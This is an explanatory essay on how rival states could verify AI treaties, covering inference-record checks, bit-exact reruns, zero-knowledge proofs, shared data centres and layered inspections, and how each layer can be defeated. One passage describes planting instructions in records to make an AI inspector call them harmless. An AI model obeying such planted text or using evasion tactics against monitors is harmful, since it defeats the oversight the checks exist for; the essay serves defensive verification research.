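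The formula also assumes that a check detects every violation it covers. If it detects only half of them, the verifier needs twice as many checks, or about 6,000 for a violation rate of 0.1%.

A computer can check whether a model is on an approved list by comparing hashes, but deciding whether a conversation about viruses is medical research or weapons work takes judgement. Cankaya would leave such judgements to AI inspectors that run only code both governments have signed. In one existing design, *Agentic Witnessing*, an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A cheat might plant text in the records that instructs the inspector to call them harmless, but the parties can re-examine old records with better software, which may expose the trick later.

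### Getting the same answer twice

All of this depends on a second run giving the same answer as the first, and rounding can make the two differ. The result of a sum can depend on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. For example, if a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

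On an AI chip the differences are tiny, but *MarginGate* (2026) explains how they can change an answer. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a change in the last bit can decide which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything after it. In one experiment, researchers gave a large model the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always pick the most likely token.

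If the prover has to explain thousands of harmless mismatches, it can hide a real violation among them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* shows how to avoid most of these mismatches by recording the conditions of each run. These include the chip type, the software, the exact model weights, how the prover divided the work among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size normally changes while the model is running, and it can be recorded as one whole number per step.

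With these conditions fixed, repeated runs matched exactly, even on different physical cards at different cloud companies. The only exceptions in these tests came from some code for compressed models that lets the chip's units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

Cankaya also built a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts how an Nvidia chip will round its results. For one of the two main kinds of block in a small model, Qwen3-4B, the program reproduced every bit of the results from four types of Nvidia chip. For the other kind, it matched all 71 million values in a test on a 4,000-token text. This matters to rivals because a state could use processors made at home to check work done on a foreign AI chip.

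Checking the records would take a modest amount of computing power. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token and a verifier that checks 3,200 records of average length a day, which is enough to catch a 0.1% violation rate with 96% probability. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three current server processors. Imitating the rounding would probably require at least ten times as many.

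The results do not yet cover everything a treaty would need. Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips, although the method should work on others. The program also does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Most of the leading systems are of this type. Repeated runs of such models on real chips did match, however.

Training is the largest gap. Some common training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although versions with a fixed order exist and leading developers already prefer them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) checks training by rerunning blocks of it and allowing small differences. Longer blocks require the prover to compute fewer hashes, but they give rounding errors more time to build up.

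When an exact match is not possible, the verifier can use statistics. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) rerun the model with the same random numbers and measure how far each recorded token is from the expected one. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. They first measure honest runs to learn how much difference is normal, then flag outputs that differ by more. Within 300 tokens, this method could almost perfectly detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Checking is also often three to five times faster than generating, because the verifier can feed in the whole text at once.

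The weakness is in deciding how much variation counts as normal. In one test, the honest runs came from two types of Nvidia chip, and the extra variation made a small change in the model's settings much harder to detect. A prover that uses many kinds of chip could ask the verifier to allow more variation and then cheat within that limit.

### Replacing the guarded room with a proof

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the guarded room, because the verifier can check them on its own computer without seeing the model. Cankaya treats them as a fallback to adopt if they become practical, partly because generating them takes so much computation. The paper bases its estimates on zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove a 2,048-token run of a 13-billion-parameter model.

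That price has since fallen sharply. *Sable* (Solberg 2026) proves a 4,096-token run of a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for about 6.4 cents. At that rate, 3,000 proofs would take 77 hours of chip time and cost $192. Each proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the original calculation, so proving every request would be far too expensive, but proving a sample costs little. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public.

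FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights. Its proofs cover a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, it handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100, in pieces of 1,024 tokens. At that rate, one chip could prove 3,000 pieces in less than eight hours, although by default each proof checks only the token that follows the piece. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

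For a sample of this size, cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle. A harder problem is that Sable and FlashProve prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while data centres normally run models with rounded fractions. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original 32-billion-parameter model only 86% of the time. FlashProve's version differs from the original at 7% to 9% of positions. Unless a prover served customers with the whole-number version, some of its honest answers would have no valid proof.

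Song (2026) tries to avoid this in *FlashProve-Next* by proving random pieces of the ordinary calculation and allowing for normal rounding. In tests on about 3.8 million honest pieces, the system raised no false alarms. But its default settings can accept an answer even if almost half of the computation behind it is wrong. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples per answer instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof. The defaults are meant to catch companies that substitute a cheaper model, which usually changes most of the calculation, but a treaty would probably need a stricter limit.

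Methods that need much less computation give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot check that takes milliseconds for a model on which zkLLM takes 388 seconds. The check reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate results, so a prover with a secret model would want to use it only inside a guarded room.

Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times for a 512-token challenge ranging from 16 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. If that rate held for a trillion-parameter model, each commitment would take about a day and a half on the same equipment. Leading developers train on trillions of tokens, so a verifier could sample only a tiny part of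 the run.

A proof also does not cover work that the taps missed or show that an answer was lawful. In principle, the prover could run an agreed AI inspector on the record and produce a second proof of the inspector's verdict.

### One data centre for both governments

Harack and colleagues also begin with commitments, which could come from security features already in some AI chips or from new network devices much like the taps. But the checking happens in a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The prover sends it encrypted records, and the verifier can send it secret tests. The data centre checks the records against the commitments, runs the tests and releases only the results. A developer therefore cannot train a model to pass the tests, and the verifier does not see the model.

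This works only if both governments trust the same machines. Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors from both sides examine all the hardware and then monitor it continuously, and that each side review and test the code. The verification devices would do only narrow tasks, so the parties could test them from outside or manufacture them together. They could use an older factory to make them, because such devices don't need the most advanced chips.

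The neutral data centre is harder because it has to run large models, and inspectors cannot fully verify the advanced chips that normally do this. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for the data centre as a subject for more research.

Slow chips might be enough, because the data centre would check only a sample of the records. Checking Cankaya's 3,200 records a day requires about 44 trillion operations a second. If a jointly made chip could do 100 billion a second, roughly as many as the best chips of the mid-2000s, the arithmetic would take about 440 chips running at full speed, or 4,400 if imitating another chip's rounding took ten times as much work. Two large states could afford such a big project, but they would still have to agree that neither had sabotaged the design, the factory or the memory chips.

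If one side compromised the neutral data centre, it could read the other side's secrets and forge verdicts on its own conduct. In Cankaya's room, if one compromised computer forged a verdict, the verdicts from the other two would still differ from it. However, one neutral site is easier to guard than a room in every data centre. Cankaya recognises this advantage but would prefer that secrets never leave the prover's building, even encrypted. The parties could also combine the two designs by putting separate national computers inside a jointly guarded building, sharing the building and its guards but not the processors.

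Harack and colleagues judge which kinds of agreement states could verify now, and which they could verify after five years of serious work.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
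| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that gives away knowledge or chips must accept the risk that the recipient will misuse them. The agreements in the first three rows need no new verification hardware, but none of them requires a state to restrict its own AI. Only rules on what a data centre may compute need the new devices and the neutral site.

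The "yes" for those rules is encouraging because Harack and colleagues reached it under pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work. But the forecast depends on governments making the effort and on someone solving the shared data centre problem.

### Thirty years of equipment for warhead inspections

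Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. An inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, but the warhead's radiation would reveal how it works. An *information barrier* measures the radiation and shows only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. The warhead's owner worries that the device will store or transmit the measurement, while the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show green.

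Cankaya describes two American systems that tried to satisfy both sides with devices that do very little, which makes them easier to trust. CIVET analyses the radiation with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect fully, and shows the inspectors only whether the object passes. TRIS uses custom hardware that performs one operation, analysing a compressed radiation reading.

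In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University took this further by building an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that also powered the Apple II home computer. When those chips were made, nobody had a reason to sabotage them for a future warhead inspection. The 6502 has a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

An earlier Princeton design, a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, keeps the secret measurement out of electronics. Before the inspection, the owner loads each detector with a hidden number of counts. If a genuine warhead will add 300 counts to one detector and 600 to another, the owner loads them with 700 and 400. Both then finish at 1,000, and the inspector learns that the warhead matches without learning its radiation pattern.

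Even so, Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The nuclear record is fairly good evidence that rivals could agree on a device that compares two hashes. It is much weaker evidence that they could agree on a shared data centre that runs AI models, which would need either chips millions of times more complex than the 6502 or thousands of simpler chips. The record also suggests that proofs deserve more attention than their present limitations might imply, because they remove the need for a shared machine.

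### Telling a fault from cheating

When a second run does not match the record, somebody has to find out whether a cosmic ray flipped a bit, an engineer logged the wrong software version, or the prover forged the record. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it, and to agree on steps that reveal more information as suspicion grows. The working paper does not settle what those steps should be.

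The rate of honest faults determines how the parties should respond to a single mismatch. If one honest record in 100,000 fails a check by accident and the verifier checks 3,000 records a day, at least one false alarm will occur on about 3% of days, or 11 days a year. If the parties investigate only when two records fail on the same day, false alarms will trigger an investigation on about one day in six years. However, the chance of catching a 0.1% violation rate on any given day falls from 95% to 80%. The chance of catching it within two days is 96%.

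This works if faults are independent, like those caused by cosmic rays, but a single software bug can spoil thousands of records at once. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in their answers. Under a treaty, that bug could have looked like a large, systematic violation. Many mismatches therefore show that something is seriously wrong, but not that anyone intended it.

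Exact re-computation lets the parties test a prover's excuse for a mismatch. If the prover says it logged a batch of four requests when there were five, the computers can run the work again with five. An exact match across millions of values would be very strong evidence that the explanation is true. If no plausible setting reproduces the record, the prover will find the mismatch much harder to explain. With approximate matching, several explanations may fit equally well.

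The parties could then take a larger sample from the same servers and week. If 1% of those records are bad, another 300 checks will have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An error caused by a cosmic ray will not recur, and errors caused by a bug should stop once engineers have fixed it. If mismatches continue after the repair, or appear mainly in records from one secretive customer, cheating becomes the more likely explanation.

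None of this can prove what an official intended. A careful cheat may design a violation to look like a common bug and repeat it only as often as the bug would plausibly occur. The agreement could limit such cheating by making the prover responsible for its error rate. A state whose records fail too often would have to repair the system or switch off the affected servers, whether or not anyone could show bad faith.

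### The first pilots

Two companies are testing parts of these systems on real AI chips, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 blog post from the engineering firm Amodo. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot therefore tests approximate matching, where the choice of alarm threshold matters most.

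The startup Lucid Computing operates a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team decides how to attack the verification equipment and publishes its findings, including failures. The red team's independence is valuable because a company that sells verification equipment has a reason to choose easy tests.

The post describes the equipment but gives no measurements. The most useful measurements would be the share of the red team's hidden jobs that escape detection and the rate of false alarms in ordinary work. If one honest record in 1,000 failed its check, a verifier that examined 3,000 records would have to investigate about three false alarms each day.

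## Six layers of checks, and what happens when one is compromised

The pilots test one kind of equipment at a time. A treaty would probably combine several kinds of check, so that a cheat who evaded the network taps would still have to evade the power meters and keep the engineers quiet. Baker and colleagues, whose RAND working paper describes how whistleblowers could reach a verifier, also worked out such a combination. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts on subjects such as computer security, hardware and AI policy. They then assembled more than 20 methods of checking into six layers, which they describe as largely independent.

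The scheme is meant for large projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Most of the layers could miss anything much smaller.

### Four claims the verifier has to confirm

The prover starts by declaring which large groups of AI chips it has and what it uses them for. The verifier then has to confirm four claims:

- **Accuracy.** The prover really did the work it declared.
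- **Compliance.** The declared work obeys the rules.
- **No hidden work.** The declared chips did nothing else on a large scale.
- **No hidden chips.** The prover has no large undeclared cluster.

If all four are true, the prover cannot have committed a large violation, except by adding up small ones of different kinds. To cheat, it needs to break only one, and it will choose the easiest. Suppose the verifier would catch a false declaration, a forbidden job or hidden work 95% of the time, but a hidden cluster only 40% of the time. A prover that wants to cheat will then build a hidden cluster, so the system as a whole will catch it only 40% of the time.

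Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar methods that together cover all four claims. Three of their layers are technical.

| Claim | Security features in the AI chips | Network taps | Power meters and other sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Chips sign a certificate for each job | Compare the traffic with the declared job | Rerun parts of the job |
| Compliance | Chips run the tests themselves | Test the model on separate computers | Test the model on separate computers |
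| No hidden work | The prover cannot delete certificates | Look for traffic that no declared job explains | Compare the chips' running time with the declared work |
| No hidden chips | Chips stop working without regular permission | Track chips from factory to scrapyard | Seal servers so that they run only permitted work |

Chip tracking and sealed servers could swap places, since neither depends on taps or sensors.

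The other three layers are the human sources described earlier: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each can help with all four claims, because every kind of violation involves someone who knows about it.

None of the layers guarantees that the compliance tests are adequate, so a model could pass every test the two governments agreed on and still be dangerous. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of judging AI systems by their behaviour, notes that six-layer schemes mainly govern the infrastructure around a model's production and calls for separate evidence about the model's inner workings.

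### Accounting for the chips' time

In the sensor layer, the verifier measures how long the chips ran, works out how long the declared jobs should have taken, and asks for an explanation of any difference.

Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Power meters confirm that all the chips were on, so the prover has 7.2 million chip-hours to explain. It declares a single training run of 10^25 operations. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the run would take

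10^25 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7.0 million chip-hours,

which explains nearly all the time. But if the prover's engineers can reach 50% of peak speed, the run takes only 5.6 million chip-hours. In the remaining 1.6 million, the chips could do another 2.8 × 10^24 operations, almost as many as DeepSeek-V3 took to train.

The verifier must therefore estimate how efficient the prover's engineers are. If it assumes 40% efficiency, a skilled prover can hide a large model. If it assumes 50%, an honest prover that manages only 40% will be unable to account for a fifth of its computing time. The verifier can't read efficiency directly from a power meter, because a chip's power draw also depends on its temperature, the type of calculation and how often it fetches data from memory.

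Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest provers run their chips more efficiently, which would leave fewer innocent explanations. More detailed sensors could also record how power rises and falls during a job, for comparison with the pattern the declared job should produce. Nobody yet knows how easily a cheat could imitate that pattern.

### What is ready and what is not

The personnel layers could start soonest, since whistleblower offices, interviews and spies have long histories and need no new equipment. But nobody knows how well they would work against a state that kept its secret project small and watched everyone in it.

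Sensors and taps need more preparation. Engineers can add both to existing data centres, but an accurate system might need one device for every AI chip, which would mean manufacturing millions. Taps between individual chips would also require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the building. Such a tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to sample the traffic or analyse it immediately. Researchers do not yet know how to prove, even from a complete record of the traffic, that a cluster ran only the declared program. The boundary taps described earlier avoid much of this difficulty but capture less of the traffic.

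Security features inside the chips come last. They could reveal more than any outside device, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of AI chips is secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the security features of Intel and AMD processors. Software updates cannot fix most flaws in the silicon, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest starting with methods that are closer to ready and perhaps adding chip features later.

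For the technical layers, they recommend building and piloting prototypes, then inviting the best available attackers to break them before starting mass production. Funding has been tiny compared with the task. In 2024, grants for research on one leading family of monitoring devices totaled $4.1 million.

Estimates of how long the work will take differ widely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists who advise the Secretary-General, estimates that sophisticated checks inside chips will take "a few years" to develop and install widely. Experts consulted for the brief disagreed about hardware that rival states could use to check each other. Some thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while others thought it was impossible.

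Some simpler checks could start earlier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines measures that the United States could introduce in about a year. These would check whether exported chips stay where they should, whether the buyers are legitimate, and whether anyone uses the chips for prohibited work. Avellar and Grunewald think the same measures could help monitor an international agreement, though they would miss chips China makes for itself.

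### Breaking one layer at a time

Rivals who reject each other's chips need to know how much of this system would still work if their suspicions were correct. The table shows the effect of each of three failures on its own.

| Layer | The chips' hardware anchor is false | The computers that analyse the evidence are compromised | Insiders stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Fail | Weaker | Work, but tampering is easier to hide |
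| Network taps | Weaker | Fail | Work, but tampering is easier to hide |
| Sensors | Weaker | Show only total power and running time | Work, but tampering is easier to hide |
| Whistleblowers | Work | Work | Fail |
| Interviews | Work | Work | Fail |
| Intelligence | Works | Works | Weaker |

If the maker of the prover's AI chips kept copies of the chips' secret keys, the prover could use them to forge any certificate or test result. Hidden chips that should stop working without permission would keep running. The whole chip layer would be worthless, and the verifier might not know it.

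Taps still copy whatever passes along the cables, but the false chips can make the traffic harder to interpret, for example by encrypting it with keys that the verifier does not have or hiding messages in data that looks normal. Reruns are also less reliable if the verifier uses the same model of chip. Baker and colleagues suggest having the prover convert its code to run on hardware that the verifier trusts. The verifier could also imitate the suspect chip in software, although one interviewee warned that this might take 10,000 times as much computation and would be practical only for very small jobs. Cankaya's program needs far less computation because it imitates only how the chip rounds numbers.

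A power meter does not depend on the chip's keys, but a chipmaker that helps the prover can also lie about the chip's speed. If the published speed is only 80% of the real one, the prover can finish its declared work in 80% of the expected time and use the rest for something else. To detect this, the verifier would have to compare the chip with others it knows or take samples apart.

Insiders may even expose the false anchor. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing said that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several approvals. Copying keys at the factory would probably involve fewer people. Either way, the verifier would need contact with staff at the chipmaker as well as at the AI laboratory.

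The monitoring equipment may be compromised even if the chips are sound. If a single tap leaves out part of the traffic, the power records may still show that the chips were busy for longer than the declared work required. A compromised analysis computer would do much more damage, because the tap and sensor layers both use separate, secured computers to rerun jobs and test models, and the chip layer may send its records there too. If both governments rely on the same compromised computers, an attacker could forge the verdicts on all the declared work, even if the taps and meters work correctly. Cankaya's separate national computers would reduce this risk.

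Inspectors could still use the raw power readings, because they can read a meter without an analysis computer. If someone has tampered with the meters as well, satellite estimates are probably accurate enough to expose a site that reported half its real consumption. They would not expose a site that left out 10%, which is equivalent to 10,000 chips at a site with 100,000.

Finally, suppose the equipment works but the state has silenced its people. It might threaten their families, or employ only a few loyal researchers and leave most of the work to AI systems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews fail because they rely on the same people. Intelligence agencies lose potential informants but can still intercept messages and take satellite pictures.

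This failure is most serious for the search for hidden chips. Chip tracking struggles with chips made before the treaty. A lock that disables undeclared chips has a similar gap, because older clusters lack it and somebody has to find them first. Baker and colleagues expect to close these gaps largely with help from people and satellites. If the people say nothing, a state with an old stock of chips and a well-hidden building has a good chance of escaping notice.

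### When three checks are worth only one

Suppose three independent checks would each catch a certain violation half the time. The cheat escapes only if all three miss it, so the chance of catching it is

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%.

If two of the checks use the same compromised device, both miss the violation every time. Only the third check still works, so the chance of detection falls to 50%. A single fault or compromise that disables several checks at once is called a *common-cause failure*. The same problem arises in power stations, where two backup pumps are little better than one if a flood can stop both.

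The verifier may not know which situation it is in. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the device is compromised, it will estimate its chance of catching the cheat as

0.8 × 87.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 80%.

A prover that has compromised the device knows that the real chance of detection is 50%. Suppose it would gain 30 by cheating and lose 50 if caught, so that deterrence requires a detection chance above 60%. The verifier believes the chance is comfortably above that threshold, while the prover has good reason to cheat.

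Another check helps only if it does not share the weakness. A third method that used the same device would leave the detection chance at 50%. One that used different equipment would raise it to 65%, enough to deter this prover, even if it caught the cheat just 30% of the time. The verifier therefore gains more from a mediocre check with separate equipment and staff than from an excellent one that depends on a device it already uses.

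### One government behind several layers

Baker and colleagues consider a state that can make its chip designers, factories, cloud companies and AI developers work together to deceive the verifier. Their layers are technically independent, since a flaw in a chip does not break a power meter or stop an engineer from talking. That independence helps against accidental failures, but it helps less against a government, which can order all of these failures on the same day.

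If all six layers worked independently and each caught a violation half the time, together they would catch it 98% of the time. If the government controls the chip supply and the staff, it can forge the chip certificates and silence whistleblowers and interviewees. That leaves taps, sensors and foreign intelligence, which together would catch a violation 87.5% of the time. If the government also compromises the computers that analyse the taps and sensors, only intelligence is left, and the chance falls to 50%. Real layers will not all be equally good, but the order of the losses is realistic, because the state loses nothing by corrupting its own chips and staff, while reaching the verifier's computers or satellites is much harder.

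The claim that the six layers are largely independent is therefore too generous for a treaty between rivals. It is safer to count the parties that control the evidence, which gives perhaps three sources: the prover's chips and people, the monitoring equipment, and the intelligence the verifier collects itself. The monitoring equipment is a separate source only if each side brings its own. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier can run its analysis on devices from several suppliers, so that one company's backdoor does not affect them all.

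The layers' best defence is that a state needs more accomplices for each one it attacks. In the earlier example, a secret project with 30 people had a 14% chance that at least one of them would talk. If defeating the taps, sensors and chip features requires another 60 specialists, the chance rises to 36%. Some of those specialists are rare. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so a verifier could invite many of the most capable ones to talk.

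This defence relies on people who are free enough to take the risk. If the state can reduce each person's chance of talking from 0.5% to 0.05%, the chance that at least one of the same 90 people talks is only about 4%. The technical layers would then lose much of the protection the human layers were supposed to provide.

Nuclear inspections in China suggest that verification can be possible under state control. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, the IAEA works there alongside two regulators within Party-led ministries. The regulators are not independent, but the arrangement has provided a working system of technical checks. However, China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection, so the IAEA's work there has never tested whether it could catch a determined cheat.

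The IAEA can also look for material residue, which AI inspectors cannot do because a training run leaves only heat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists environmental sampling among the IAEA's tools. Inspectors wipe surfaces to collect tiny traces of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal undeclared work even if the accounts are false and the staff say nothing.

### What Chinese and Western researchers can agree on

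On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by twelve authors from both sides. It draws lessons from past cooperation and examines how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

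Most of the methods described so far fit one of these headings. Inspectors and whistleblowers provide oversight, cryptographic proofs provide proof in the strict sense, and taps, meters and chip features are part of the infrastructure. Shih and colleagues call the approaches complementary, which is a weaker claim than calling them largely independent. Complementary methods may each do something the other cannot, as a lock and a smoke alarm do, so if one fails, the other does not necessarily take over.

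Shih and colleagues are also more cautious about what comes next. They write that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry. Baker and colleagues likewise list many unsolved problems, but they mostly ask whether a method could work. Officials in Washington and Beijing would also have to allow the method into a data centre, and a power meter that passed every laboratory test would be useless if either government refused to install it.

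For the same reason, Shih and colleagues discuss how to do verification research that both countries trust. If only American engineers have tested a tap, Beijing has little reason to believe it is safe. Joint research would let each side look for weaknesses from the start, although either could keep quiet about a flaw it hoped to use later. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its new AI dialogue with Beijing to start preparing verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical skills together.

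The UN Scientific Advisory Board would instead start with reports from developers and cryptographic records that are hard to falsify, while work on the hardware continues. It also describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run. The company that rents out the chips would confirm this notification before giving the developer access.

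Such a system would work well against a developer that tried to avoid its own government's rules, but much less well against a government that wanted to cheat, because that government could tell the cloud company to let the job through. The board recognises that rivals would need stronger hardware and would have to inspect it jointly. It finds checks built into hardware particularly attractive where the parties cannot agree on an outside auditor. But those parties may find it just as hard to agree on a chip.

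The brief should not count as independent support for the other proposals, because Baker, Harack and Scher all took part in the expert discussion that informed it. AI verification is still a small field in which the same few dozen people review and advise one another, so a mistaken assumption could easily appear in several papers.

### More checks, more access

Some layers may do more harm than good, because a government with six kinds of check may feel safe even when each is weak and nobody has measured how well they work together. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that it does not examine how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home, and it calls for more work on deliberate concealment. Its evidence that outsiders can detect a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single study. If a verifier assigned precise percentages to such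 layers and multiplied them, the result would look impressive but have little evidence to support it.

Extra layers also produce extra false alarms. If each of six independent layers has a 5% chance each year of raising a false alarm about an honest state, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26% a year. The parties could agree to act only when at least two layers raise an alarm. That would cut the risk of a false accusation to about 3% a year, and if each layer catches half of all violations, the six together would still catch 89% of them.

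The two-alarm rule protects honest states from faulty equipment, but it also helps a dishonest state that has already compromised several layers. If a state disables three of the six layers, the remaining three have a 50% chance of raising at least two alarms, compared with an 87.5% chance of raising at least one. If it disables five, it cannot be caught under this rule, because only one layer is left to raise an alarm.

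Baker and colleagues propose handling doubtful evidence in stages. The verifier would first ask for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could interview more people or examine more records at the suspicious site. It could then ask for more revealing information than the treaty normally allowed, and in an extreme case demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. One alarm would justify asking questions, but a penalty would require much stronger evidence.

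This approach also answers part of the complaint about intrusion, because the layers would usually operate at low intensity and reveal very little, perhaps only whether a check had passed. But if each of six layers had a 2% chance a year of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak would be 11% a year. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location and power of a state's computers can reveal strategic secrets. Governments could also turn monitoring tools against their own citizens or companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that danger and adds that published research on verification may show cheats what to avoid. Baker and colleagues would publish some details so that outsiders can test them, and keep others secret so that a cheat cannot prepare for everything.

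AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a simpler but much more intrusive approach, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. Inspections could begin without years of research on new devices. A state would also find it harder to silence foreign inspectors than its own engineers. But the inspectors would see many trade secrets, and they could monitor only the companies and buildings they knew about.

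A narrower rule is a less intrusive way to reduce the number of layers. If an agreement limits only how many AI chips each state may own, the verifier does not need to know what the chips are doing. It can skip the checks on accuracy, compliance and hidden work, along with the taps and analysis computers they require, and focus entirely on finding hidden chips. A compromised anchor would then matter much less, because inspectors can count a chip without relying on data from it.
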